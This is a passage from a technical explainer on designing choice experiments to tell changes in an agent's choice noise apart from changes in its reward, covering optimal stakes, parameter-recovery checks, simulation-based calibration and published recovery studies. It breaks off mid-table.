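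Spreading the stakes further apart helps to a limited extent. Yang and Stufken show that when all the available log-odds lie on one side of zero, two stakes are again sufficient, and one of them can be the stake closest to indifference. If the experimenter cannot bring the log-odds below 1, the D-optimal design uses stakes with log-odds of 1 and 3.18. This design cuts the variance of log β by more than half, but the variance is still 4.5 times that of the D-optimal design with unrestricted stakes.

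Most of the loss disappears if the experimenter can reach the indifference point without crossing it. The experimenter can then estimate g from trials at that point, and after that β from trials at log-odds of 2.40. *A note on locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (2019) covers a related case, a logistic model with two factors that cannot be negative. In that model, the best levels for each factor are zero and the solution of the same equation that gives 2.40 here.

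### Anchor pairs that are too close or too easy

The same formula applies to anchor options. If two anchors differ in reward by d, the agent's log-odds of choosing the better one are β × d, and N choices between them give an estimate of log β with variance 1/(N × p(1 − p) × (β × d)²). If the experimenter knows only that d has stayed the same, each period contributes this variance to the estimated log ratio of the later β to the earlier one.

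If β is 2 and the anchors differ by 0.1 units, the log-odds are 0.2, the agent picks the better anchor 55% of the time, and the variance is 101/N. Calibrating β with this pair would take 44 times as many choices as with a pair at log-odds of 2.40, and if the anchors were equally rewarding, no number of choices would be enough.

Very easy choices are wasteful for a different reason. If the anchors differ by four units, the log-odds are 8 and the agent picks the worse one about once in 3,000 choices. The formula gives a variance of 47/N, about 20 times the minimum, and even that is optimistic for a realistic experiment, because there is a 94% chance that the agent makes no errors in 200 choices. Without errors, the likelihood keeps rising as β increases, so the best-fitting β is infinite. Statisticians call this problem separation, and Atkinson and Woods connect it with the low information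 in near-certain responses.

For an agent with β = 2, the ideal pair of anchors differs by 1.2 units. If β then falls to 1, the log-odds for that pair fall to 1.2 and the variance rises from 2.28/N to 3.90/N, which is still tolerable.

Anchors also take up trials that provide no information about g. If the experimenter uses half of the choices for an ideal anchor pair and half for the target option at its indifference point, the variances are 4.55/N for log β and 8/(β²N) for g. Both are larger than in the D-optimal design, where every choice provides information about both parameters. An experimenter may still prefer anchors if fees and bonuses are impractical, or if there is reason to doubt that the agent values them consistently.

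### Thresholds and slopes in psychophysics

Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to perception, have long faced the same problem. Their psychometric function gives the probability of a response at each stimulus intensity. In its logistic form, the threshold, which marks the centre of the curve, corresponds to −g, and the slope corresponds to β.

Shen, Dai and Richards (2014), in *A MATLAB toolbox for the efficient estimation of the psychometric function*, describe "sweet points", the intensities that minimise the expected variance of each estimate. The threshold has one sweet point, and the slope has two, near the lower and upper ends of the curve. They warn that testing only at the threshold's sweet point can bias the estimated slope. Simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* show a similar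 pattern. Procedures that concentrated on the threshold estimated it about as well as a procedure that also sampled high and low response rates, but they estimated the slope less well. The procedure with the wider sampling may have had an advantage, because it assumed the same curve that generated the simulated responses.

In *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a study of human depth perception, Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers often fix the slope of the curve rather than estimate it, because estimating both the slope and the threshold takes many more trials. If the fixed value is wrong, the threshold estimate can be biased.

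For the choice problem, the size of that bias depends on where the stakes lie relative to indifference. If equal numbers of trials lie at equal distances on either side, a wrong β makes the predicted choices too extreme or too moderate by the same amount on both sides, and with enough data the estimate of g stays correct. If all the trials are at m = 0, the error in β carries over directly to the estimate of g, as it did for the analyst who kept using an old β.

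The best stakes also depend on the shape of the curve. Cui finds that for the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution, the D-optimal response probabilities are about 87% and 13% instead of 82% and 18%. Random lapses move the best stakes closer to the centre of the curve, because an error at an easy stake may be a lapse and so gives less information about β. Lisi, in *Adaptive maximum-likelihood estimation of psychometric slope*, shows this shift for a cumulative normal curve. We can also calculate it for the logistic model. If 10% of choices are lapses and the experimenter knows the rate, the best values of β × (m + g) for estimating log β move from ±2.40 to about ±1.96, and the variance rises from 2.28/N to 3.71/N.

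### Choosing stakes without knowing β and g

These optimal stakes are all defined in log-odds, but the experimenter sets m. Placing the log-odds at ±1.54 requires setting m to −g ± 1.54/β, which depends on g and β, the quantities the experiment is meant to measure. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, meaning it is best for one particular guess of g and β.

Atkinson and Woods calculate how much D-efficiency a design loses when the indifference point is known but the guess for β is wrong. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many trials as the best one. Efficiency falls to 74.5% if the true β is half the guess, 57.6% if it is twice the guess, and 5.7% if it is four times the guess. In the last case the log-odds are beyond ±6, so the agent hardly ever errs. When β could lie anywhere in a fourfold range, the safest of their three designs is the one for the middle value, which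 has an efficiency of at least 57.6% at all three values they tested.

These percentages combine both parameters and can hide a large loss in one of them. When β is half the guess, the log-odds are only ±0.77 and the variance of log β is 7.77/N, 2.7 times its value at the D-optimal stakes. The overall efficiency is still fairly high because choices so close to indifference are good for estimating g.

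A wrong guess about g causes a different problem, because it shifts all the stakes in the same direction. If β is 2 and the experimenter underestimates g by one unit, stakes meant to give log-odds of ±1.54 actually give 0.46 and 3.54. The estimates of g and log β are then correlated at −0.64, and estimating log β with the same precision takes three times as many trials.

The parameters may change between periods, so even a perfect guess about the early period may be wrong for the later one. Suppose g stays at 1 while β falls from 2 to 1, and the experimenter uses the same stakes and N choices in each period. The variance of an estimated change is the sum of the variances of the two periods' estimates.

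| Values of m, with equal numbers of trials | Variance of the change in log β | Variance of the change in g |
|---|---|---|
| −1.77 and −0.23 (D-optimal for β = 2) | 10.7/N | 6.3/N |
| −2.54 and 0.54 (D-optimal for β = 1) | 5.4/N | 12.9/N |
| All four | 6.9/N | 8.2/N |

The narrow stakes are better for detecting a change in reward, and the wide ones for detecting a change in temperature. Using all four levels is nearly as good as using the better pair for detecting either change, and the extra levels let the experimenter check the shape of the curve. All four are a good choice when the experimenter doesn't know which change to expect.

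A more formal approach is to describe the uncertainty with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible combination of parameters, and to choose the design with the highest average log-determinant. In *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, Idais (2026) tests when this is much better than designing for a single best guess. In his logistic example, the explanatory variable lies between 0 and 1, and the best guess for both the intercept and the slope is 3. The locally optimal design has levels at 0 and 0.675. If the intercept and slope each lie between 2 and 4, that design is more than 99.99% as efficient as the best averaged design. If they lie between −2 and 8, the best averaged design has three levels, at 0, about 0.4 and 1, and the local design is 93% as efficient.

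That loss is not directly comparable with the 5.7% efficiency in the example from Atkinson and Woods, though it looks small beside it. Idais compares a design's average performance over the prior with that of the best compromise, which itself does badly for some parameter values. Atkinson and Woods compare a design with the best one for a single true value. A design that does well on average can still do badly for an experimenter who tests only one agent. Idais also stresses that his percentages are specific to the parameter values and priors he studied.

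Atkinson and Woods describe other ways to deal with the uncertainty. A maximin design maximises efficiency in the worst case, although that case may be very unlikely. A cluster design is easier to compute. The experimenter draws parameter values from the prior, finds the best stakes for each draw, groups similar stakes and uses the centre of each group. *Optimal designs for 2^k factorial experiments with binary response* (2011) offers another shortcut, averaging the information matrix over the prior and then maximising the determinant of that average. For the factorial experiments it covers, the resulting designs are very good substitutes for those based on the average log-determinant. Experimenters who can analyse choices as they arrive can also update their guesses and change the stakes during the experiment.

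Determinants are a poor guide when the data may fit two separate explanations. For example, an analyst might think that either β or g probably halved, and that small changes in both are unlikely. The probability distribution over parameters then has two peaks. In *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models via Mutual Information*, Kleinegesse, Drovandi and Gutmann (2020) point out that a Bayesian version of D-optimality, based on the covariance of the parameters after the data are collected, heavily penalises such distributions. They recommend instead maximising mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, which does not assume a single peak.

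In *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023), Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues applied this criterion to bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. They optimised those chances for each block of trials, averaging over a prior on the parameters of the players' decision process. The optimised designs produced more informative estimates and separated the parameters better than designs common in the literature, in simulations and in an online experiment with human participants.

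## How is a parameter-recovery check carried out?

The variance formulas for log β and g are large-sample approximations and are valid only if the fitting works. A parameter-recovery check tests the stakes, the number of choices and the fitting code together, using simulated agents with known β and g. In the standard method, as Wilson and Collins describe it, the experimenter simulates choices from known parameter values, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. If the two agree poorly, either the code has a bug, which Wilson and Collins call fairly likely in their experience, or the experiment is too small for the model.

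### The procedure

A design meant to explain a change needs a check that covers both periods:

1. Fix the design: the stakes or anchor pairs, and the number of choices at each, before and after the suspected change.
2. Draw true values of β and g for the first period, then draw a change in each for the second.
3. Simulate the choices. For each trial, compute P(A) from β × (m + g), draw a random number between 0 and 1, and record a choice of A if the number is below P(A).
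4. Fit the model to the simulated choices exactly as the real analysis will, and subtract the early estimates from the later ones.
5. Compare the estimated changes in log β and g with the true changes.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, then repeat the whole check over a grid of other stakes and other numbers of choices.

The range of true values in step 2 affects the result. Wilson and Collins recommend matching it to earlier fits or published values, or making it as wide as possible if the model is new. Agents with different but very high values of β behave almost identically, so most experiments can't recover β in that range. Leaving these agents out makes the results look better, but it is justified only if the real agent is unlikely to have such a high β.

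The experimenter has to simulate more than one pair of true values, because an analysis can work for some agents and fail for others. Repeating the simulation with the same pair would not reveal this, and a single successful simulation is even weaker evidence. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, point out that a coding error that greatly inflates the uncertainty can look like a success, because a very wide interval nearly always contains the true value.

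Step 4 is easy to get wrong because whoever runs the simulation knows the true parameter values. A search that starts near those values may find them easily, while one that starts elsewhere may stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. Wilson and Collins advise running each fit several times from random starting points and keeping the best result. The true values are unknown when analyzing real choices, so the check and the real analysis should use the same starting points, chosen without using the true values.

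*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) bases the number of repetitions on the Monte Carlo standard error, the uncertainty that comes from running a finite number of simulations. For example, checking whether 95% confidence intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, with a standard error of half a percentage point, requires 95 × 5 / 0.5² = 1,900 repetitions. With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare most designs.

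### Four kinds of simulated agent

The simulated agents should include some with no change, some with a change in temperature only, some with a change in reward only and some with both. Suppose an analyst offers A with no added stake and assumes that β is 2 in both periods. With plenty of choices, the analysis gives these results:

| Simulated agent | β | g | True change in g | Estimated change in g |
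|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2, then 2 | 1, then 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature only | 2, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reward only | 2, then 2 | 1, then 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 2, then 1 | 1, then 2 | +1 | 0 |

A check that used only the no-change and reward-only agents would show perfect recovery. The fault shows up with the temperature-only agent, whose extra noise appears as a loss of reward. The analysis also detects no change in the last agent, although that agent values A twice as much as before.

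To catch such errors, the experimenter should make four plots, one for each pairing of an estimated change with a true change. The points should lie near the diagonal when both axes show the same parameter, and should show no trend when the axes show different parameters whose true changes are independent. If the estimated change in g falls as the true β falls, noise is showing up in the estimates as a loss of interest.

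*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports an error of this kind in simulations of a learning model. When the true learning rate was above 0.5, the average estimated learning rate hardly depended on the true rate and mostly followed the amount of noise in the simulated choices. The noise estimates showed almost no bias when plotted against the true learning rate, so the experimenter has to check each parameter's estimate against the true value of the other.

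Another way to test for this is to change one parameter and count false alarms in the others. *Depressive symptoms are associated with blunted reward learning in social contexts*, a study of people, reports 100 simulations for each parameter, each with 100 participants. The researchers made that parameter vary with an invented depression score and drew the others at random. The fits detected the true relationship every time. False alarms in other parameters occurred in fewer than 10% of cases, except for the learning rate and choice temperature in a "private" condition, which was not the researchers' focus. Such an exception would be serious for an experimenter who wants to diagnose a change in temperature.

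If the real analysis will end in a verdict such as "temperature only", the check should apply the same rule to every simulated agent. The results form a confusion matrix, a table of how often each kind of agent receives each verdict. Wilson and Collins use five models of how people choose between slot machines to show that such a table is easy to misread. In their noisier simulations, the analysis always classified agents that chose at random correctly. Yet a verdict of random choice was right only 54% of the time, assuming all five kinds of agent were equally common, because other noisy agents often received it too. The analysis classified the most complex kind of agent correctly only 30% of the time, but that verdict was right 97% of the time. In the same way, an analysis could classify every reward-only agent correctly and still often be wrong when its verdict is a change in reward.

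### Measuring the agreement

Four quantities summarise how well the estimates match the true values:

- bias, the average of the estimate minus the true value;
- root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the two;
- correlation, the covariance of the estimates and true values divided by the product of their standard deviations;
- coverage, the share of intervals, usually 95% intervals, that contain the true value.

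The squared RMSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, so the RMSE captures both systematic and random error. Correlation is insensitive to much of the systematic error, because it equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even one far from the diagonal.

For example, suppose four agents have β = 1 and g values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. An analyst who offers only m = 0 and assumes β is 2 will estimate g as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The correlation between the true and estimated values is 1, but every estimate is half the true value, the bias is −0.625 and the RMSE is 0.68.

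Ignoring such errors is sometimes reasonable. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* uses a squared correlation instead of RMSE to ignore differences in overall scale, which didn't affect the interpretation of its estimates. An experimenter who wants to know whether a reward has halved can't ignore differences in scale.

Correlation also depends on the range of true values. If the errors have standard deviation e and are unrelated to the true values, which have standard deviation t, the correlation is

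t / √(t² + e²).

Suppose e is 0.35 for log β. If the simulated β values are spread evenly on a log scale between 1 and 2, t is 0.20 and the correlation is 0.50. If they run from 0.1 to 10, t is 1.33 and the correlation is 0.97. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* gives a common rule of thumb that a correlation above 0.75 is good and one above 0.90 is excellent. By this rule, recovery with the same e is poor over the narrow range of β and excellent over the wide one.

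The error is the same size in both periods, and the difference in log β between them has a standard error of about 0.5. Halving β changes log β by 0.69, which is only 1.4 standard errors, so the design would miss most halvings.

*Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models* uses scatterplots, correlations and RMSE together, because correlations, unlike RMSE, can be compared across parameters measured on different scales. For agents with no true change, correlation is undefined, and only bias, RMSE and coverage are useful. For the other agents, it helps to compare the RMSE of an estimated change with the smallest change the experimenter wants to detect.

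A bias of zero can also be misleading. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* describes a procedure for analysing medical trials whose estimates were correct on average but almost never close to the truth, because they fell into two clusters on either side of it. An analysis that attributes every change entirely to β or entirely to g could produce the same pattern when both have changed. A histogram of the estimates would clearly show the two clusters.

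Coverage measures whether the analysis's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If 95% intervals contain the true change only 80% of the time, the experimenter will be overconfident about the cause. The width of the intervals also matters, because very wide intervals can have perfect coverage and still be useless.

### Simulation-based calibration

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution and updates it with the choices to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of β and g. Software usually represents the posterior by a set of random draws. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues introduced, tests whether those draws come from the correct posterior.

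The experimenter draws a true β and g from the prior, simulates choices, fits the model and takes, say, 99 independent draws from the posterior. The rank of the true β is the number of draws below it, from 0 to 99. If the software is correct, the true value behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram of ranks over many repetitions should be flat, apart from random variation. The same applies to g and to the changes in both parameters.

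The shape of the histogram helps to diagnose errors:

| Histogram of ranks | What is wrong with the posterior |
|---|---|
| Hump in the middle | Too wide, so the analysis is underconfident |
| High at both ends | Too narrow, so the analysis is overconfident |
| Rising towards high ranks | Too low on average |
| Rising towards low ranks | Too high on average |

Narrow spikes at the two ends can also mean that successive draws are too similar, a common problem with the algorithms that produce the draws. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions for each bar, so a histogram with 20 bars takes about 400 fits.

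A flat histogram does not show that the choices are informative. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, note that software that ignored the choices and returned the prior would also pass this test. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, catch this error by also ranking the likelihood, which measures how well each set of parameter values fits the simulated data. The true values usually fit the data they generated better than random draws from the prior do, so if the software returns the prior, the likelihood ranks are unevenly spread.

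Even this stricter test checks the software and not the design. If every choice is at m = 0, β and g are impossible to separate. A correct posterior will then be precise about β × g and uncertain about each factor. That uncertainty is justified, so all the histograms will be flat.

*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) uses a second measure, posterior contraction, to assess how much the data reduce uncertainty about a parameter. It is 1 minus the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance, so 0 means the variance did not change and 1 means no uncertainty remains. In the example with m = 0, suppose g is positive and log β and log g have independent normal priors with equal variance. Even unlimited choices determine only the sum of log β and log g, which halves the variance of each, so the contraction for log β cannot exceed 0.5. With two different stakes,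 it approaches 1 as the number of choices grows.

The experimenter can also repeat the calibration after collecting real data. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that tests whether the software works for the observed data, rather than for everything the prior allows.

### When the fit fails

Some simulated data sets have no finite best-fitting β. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices, 10 at each of the two stakes that are best for estimating log β, where the log-odds are ±2.40. In about 18% of data sets, the agent always picks A at the good stake and B at the bad one, so the estimate of β is infinite, as it is with an anchor pair that is too easy.

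That figure covers all the failures only if the experimenter already knows g. When both parameters are unknown, the estimate of β is infinite if the agent makes the same choice every time at even one stake. For example, if the agent picks A ten times out of ten at the good stake and once out of ten at the bad one, the best-fitting log-odds are infinite at the good stake and −2.2 at the bad one, so a line through them is infinitely steep. The agent makes the same choice every time at one or both stakes in 66% of these data sets, compared with 27% at the D-optimal stakes, where the log-odds are ±1.54.

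Software may not warn that an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, estimated the strength of basketball teams with a model of the same form as the Boltzmann rule for two options. One team, the Philadelphia 76ers, had lost all 17 of its games, so its estimated strength should have been minus infinity. A standard program returned −19.24 with a standard error of 845 and no warning. A reader who accepted those numbers would have found no evidence that the team was weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

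Deleting the failed fits biases the check. In the 20-choice example with β = 2, every remaining data set has at least one unexpected choice at each stake. This limits the estimate to at most 1.83, so all the remaining estimates are too low, and they average about 1.56. The experimenter would conclude that the design underestimates β by 22%, when the deletion caused the underestimate.

More choices help some agents more than others. With 200 choices at the same two stakes, the agent makes the same choice every time at one or both stakes in about 0.03% of data sets if β is 2, but in 69% if β is 4. Very noisy agents cause a different failure. If β is 0.25, the agent chooses A no more often at the good stake than at the bad one in about a third of 20-choice data sets, so β has no positive estimate. Deleting the failed data sets therefore removes agents from both ends of the range of β.

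van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, found that deletion could distort results considerably even when only about 5% of data sets failed in this way. In their smallest samples it reversed the sign of the apparent bias. Keeping whatever numbers the software returned was no solution, because those numbers depended on arbitrary settings.

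Such distortions have affected a widely used rule for medical studies, which requires ten events, such as deaths, for each variable in a logistic regression. According to Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, the handling of failed fits drove the findings behind that rule. They reviewed 482 simulation studies and found that only 23% mentioned failures or other missing results. They recommend always reporting the number of missing results, even if it is zero. They also warn that running extra simulations to replace the failures does not remove the bias, because the replacements come only from data sets that are easy to fit.

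A better remedy is Firth's correction, which adds a penalty to the likelihood. With two stakes, this is equivalent to adding half a choice of A and half a choice of B at each stake before fitting. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the corrected estimates are always finite, though the penalty pulls the predicted choices towards 50/50. In the 20-choice example, the average estimate of β across all data sets is 1.83, much closer to the true value of 2 than the 1.56 from deletion. van Smeden and colleagues found almost no bias with this correction in their simulations, where the effects were weaker.

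An experimenter who uses the correction in the check must also use it on the real choices. If they leave it out, they should count each failed fit as a case in which they could not identify the cause, and report how often this happens for each kind of agent.

### What a pass means

A pass means the design works if the model is true and the agent's parameters lie in the simulated range. Wilson and Collins call this the best-case scenario, because the same model generates the choices and fits them. They advise researchers to compare the estimates from real data with the simulated range, and to repeat the check if the estimates fall outside it.

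A parameter-recovery check involves no real choices, so it can't provide evidence that a model's cognitive assumptions hold for real data. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), on how travellers learn from experience, nevertheless treats successful recovery as such evidence.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) is more careful about a similar check. Its simulated agents followed the fitted model's own policies, and the paper acknowledges that telling a shift in planning depth from choice noise that varies with the situation would require independently generated agents.

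The check can miss a similar error in the added-stake design. If every simulated agent values a unit of m equally in both periods, the check will pass, even though the analysis would misjudge an agent who valued it half as much in the second period. To detect this error, the experimenter has to simulate agents that break the model's assumptions and fit the usual model to their choices.

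## How accurately have published simulations recovered choice noise and preferences?

Published simulations have recovered choice noise and preferences well in some designs and badly in others, and the selection of choices has often mattered more than their number. In one set of simulations with 60 choices each, the average error in the inverse temperature ranged from about 25% to about 450%, depending on the choices and how the researchers scaled utility. Most of the studies simulate people rather than AI systems, and they estimate parameters at a single time rather than the change between two times.

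### Opposite preferences, almost identical choices

The most detailed results come from Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, who simulated people choosing between pairs of gambles. In their model, a payment of x has utility x^α. An agent with α below 1 is risk-averse and prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payout, while an agent with α above 1 is risk-seeking. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and

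log-odds of choosing Y over X = θ × (expected utility of Y − expected utility of X).

The consistency parameter θ is an inverse temperature, and α describes the agent's preferences. In principle, two different pairs of gambles are enough to determine both. Olschewski and colleagues use two pairs from a widely used set to show that this theoretical result can be of little help in practice.

| Choice | α = 0.8, θ = 0.12 | α = 1.2, θ = 0.0188 |
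|---|---|---|
| B (8 with a 2% chance, otherwise 56) over A (18 with a 37% chance, otherwise 41) | 74% | 74% |
| D (29 with a 12% chance, otherwise 45) over C (27 with a 76% chance, otherwise 47) | 63% | 63% |

One agent is risk-averse and the other risk-seeking, but their choice probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. An experimenter who knew the agent was one of these two would still need about 39,000 repetitions of each choice to tell which one it was with 95% accuracy.

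### Three sets of gambles

In their main simulations, Olschewski and colleagues used agents with an α of 0.8 or 1.2 and set θ so that about 80% of choices went to the gamble with the higher expected utility. For each condition, they generated and refitted 10,000 data sets of 60 choices. They started the parameter search at the true values, but they report similar results from random starting points.

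They compared three sets of 60 pairs:

- The random set has random payments and probabilities.
- The no-dominance set, which is common in the literature, leaves out pairs in which one gamble is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. It also leaves out pairs with very unequal average payouts.
- The switching set contains only pairs for which the preferred gamble changes somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8.

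The errors below are averages over the two agents, as a percentage of the true value.

| Set | Average error in α | α wrong by more than 0.2 | Average overestimate of θ | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 72% of data sets | over 400% | 447% |
| No-dominance | 21% | 42% | over 100% | 168% |
| Switching | 12% | 17% | about 40% | 76% |

An error of 0.2 is enough to make a risk-averse agent look neutral or risk-seeking. With the random set, the analysis misclassified the agent in roughly 35% of data sets.

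The switching set works for much the same reason as stakes on both sides of the indifference point. Each of its pairs has a value of α at which an agent would be indifferent, so a choice is evidence about whether the agent's α is above or below that value. In the other sets, many pairs have the same preferred gamble at every plausible α. Choosing that gamble reveals little about α, and an agent who chooses the other one either has a very unusual α or is choosing noisily.

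The ranking of the sets doesn't depend on the two agents chosen for the simulations. Olschewski and colleagues also drew many pairs of agents at random and calculated how differently the agents in each pair would choose, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. The random set scored 40, the no-dominance set 86 and the switching set 191. Holt and Laury's well-known set of ten choices, repeated six times, scored 172.

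The average overestimate of θ, over 400%, may depend partly on an upper limit that the researchers set in the fitting program. For both agents in the random set, the middle 95% of estimates extends to 20 times the true θ, which suggests that the program had a limit there. Such a program returns the limit whenever the best-fitting inverse temperature is infinite, as it is for an agent that makes no errors. The median error, or the error in log θ, would describe a typical data set better.

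### Four ways to standardise utility

One problem with θ is that its unit depends on α. A gamble with equal chances of 80 and 20 is worth about 48 to an agent with α = 0.8 and about 52 to one with α = 1.2. If both agents have a θ of 1 and each chooses between the gamble and a sure amount two units below what the gamble is worth to them, the risk-averse agent picks the gamble 68% of the time and the risk-seeking agent 99%. The risk-seeking agent would need a θ of 0.15 to be as inconsistent as the risk-averse agent.

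As a result, a fit that overestimates α tends to underestimate θ. In the random set the two estimates had a correlation of −0.68. Olschewski and colleagues tested four standardisations that put utility differences on a similar scale at every α:

- Utility standardisation rescales expected utilities so that the worst gamble in the set has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1.
- Outcome standardisation rescales the payments to run from 0 to 1 before applying the power α.
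- Monetary equivalence standardisation raises each expected utility to the power 1/α, which converts it back into money.
- Variance standardisation divides the difference in expected utility by the square root of the summed variances of the two gambles' utilities.

All four brought the correlation close to zero. The table gives the average error for the agent with α = 0.8, then for the agent with α = 1.2.

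| Standardisation | α, switching set | θ, switching set | α, random set | θ, random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13%, 11% | 70%, 82% | 52%, 41% | 484%, 410% |
| Utility | 29%, 23% | 25%, 26% | 53%, 44% | 29%, 28% |
| Outcome | 15%, 12% | 25%, 25% | 51%, 43% | 92%, 53% |
| Monetary equivalence | 14%, 11% | 25%, 25% | 85%, 59% | 26%, 25% |
| Variance | 13%, 10% | 24%, 24% | 77%, 58% | 28%, 29% |

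Every standardisation makes estimates of θ far more accurate, but some make estimates of α less accurate. In the switching set, utility standardisation doubles the error in α, while variance standardisation does not increase it. In the random set, only variance and monetary equivalence standardisation increase the error in α.

Utility and outcome standardisation also both depend on the most extreme gambles or payments in the set, so adding one very large prize changes the scale for every other choice. Estimates from different sets of gambles are therefore not comparable. An experimenter who uses either method to study a change between two periods has to offer the same gambles in both.

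The gains in accuracy also depend on agents choosing by the standardised rule, because Olschewski and colleagues simulated each agent with the same rule that they later fitted. The simulations do not show which rule describes people best.

For detecting a change, comparability between estimates may matter more than accuracy. In the switching set without standardisation, an inverse temperature (θ) of 0.40 gives 80% consistency when α is 0.8, but a θ of 0.06 gives the same consistency when α is 1.2. If an agent became more willing to take risks, with α rising from 0.8 to 1.2, and stayed just as consistent, an analyst would report that θ had fallen by about 85%. With variance standardisation, θ is 5.9 at both values of α, so the analyst would correctly report only a change in preference.

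### More choices, or more distinct ones

Olschewski and colleagues needed 180 choices from the switching set to estimate α with an average error of about 5%. No realistic number of choices from the other two sets was enough. With the same 180 choices, the average error in θ was about 40%, which standardisation cut to 14%. Even with standardisation, reducing the average error in θ to 10% took 300 choices, and reducing it to 5% took about 900.

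These numbers are close to the theoretical limit. At the D-optimal stakes for the added-stake design, the standard error of log β is √(2.89/N), and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error.

| Number of choices | Average error in β, D-optimal stakes (theory) | Average error in θ, switching set with standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18% | about 25% |
| 180 | 10% | 14% |
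| 300 | 8% | 10% |
| 900 | 5% | 5% |

A well-chosen set of gambles with a suitable scale is therefore only moderately worse than ideal stakes, and the large number of trials is mostly unavoidable. Many published studies use far fewer trials, and Olschewski and colleagues cite work that estimated individual utility functions from 10 to 20 choices.

The simulations also compared 60 distinct pairs with 15 pairs shown four times each. The distinct pairs gave estimates at least as good, even though repeating a question seems a natural way to measure consistency. The difference was largest for θ. In the no-dominance set, the average error in θ for the two agents was 146% and 189% with distinct pairs, and 208% and 240% with repeated ones. In the switching set, the gap was much smaller (70% and 82% against 79% and 90%) and became trivial with more choices.

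This result is consistent with Yang and Stufken's proof that two stakes, repeated many times, are enough for the best design. Olschewski and colleagues drew their 15 pairs at random from the 60, so an unlucky draw could leave out most of the informative ones. Using distinct pairs reduces that risk when the experimenter doesn't know which pairs are informative. An experimenter who does know can repeat them without harming the estimates, although people may get bored or remember their earlier answers.

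### Drifting slot machines

Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems*, simulated a task in which a player repeatedly picks one of four slot machines whose average payouts drift over time. The simulated players keep a running estimate of each machine's payout and of how uncertain that estimate is. A softmax rule then gives each machine a weight of exp(β × value), where

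value = expected payout + φ × uncertainty + ρ (if the player chose that machine last time).

The exploration bonus φ makes players try machines they know little about, and the perseveration bonus ρ makes them repeat their last choice.

This is close to the added-stake design. Much like g, the bonus ρ is an unknown amount, in points, that the player adds to one option. The expected payouts vary from trial to trial and act as the stakes m. They fix the scale only because the analyst can calculate them, which Danwitz and colleagues could do because they set the learning parameters to their true values. When they tried to estimate these parameters too, fits to several players at once did not converge.

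The researchers drew the true values from distributions based on an earlier experiment with people. With 125 players and 300 trials each, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.91 for β, 0.95 for φ and 0.93 for ρ. They then varied the number of trials, using 64 players each time.

| Trials | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 150 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
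| 250 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The correlations rise from a little over 0.8 to about 0.93 at 300 trials, though not steadily. The dips are probably due to chance, since with 64 players a true correlation of 0.90 can easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0.84 to 0.94. The table is good evidence that 300 trials are better than 100, but not that 200 are better than 250 for estimating β.

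The researchers recovered the parameters well but often could not tell which parameters a player had. They simulated players from five models and used a standard measure of fit to select the best model for each player. They selected the correct model for 80% of players who had both an exploration bonus and a perseveration bonus, but for only 47% of those who had just the exploration bonus. An analyst choosing between a "temperature changed" model and a "reward changed" model could face the same problem.

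### Money now or money later

Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) show the effect of the design most clearly in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*. They studied choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. In the two simplest of their 11 models, a payment of x after a delay t is worth either x × exp(−k × t) or x / (1 + k × t). The discount rate k measures impatience, and the inverse temperature σ determines how closely choices follow the discounted values.

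Ballard and colleagues took three designs from earlier experiments with people. They fitted each model to the original data, drew 100 parameter combinations from the results, simulated 100 sets of answers for each combination, and refitted the model to every set. This came to 330,000 fits across all models and designs.

| Design | Choices per person | Recovery of k and σ in the two simplest models |
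|---|---|---|
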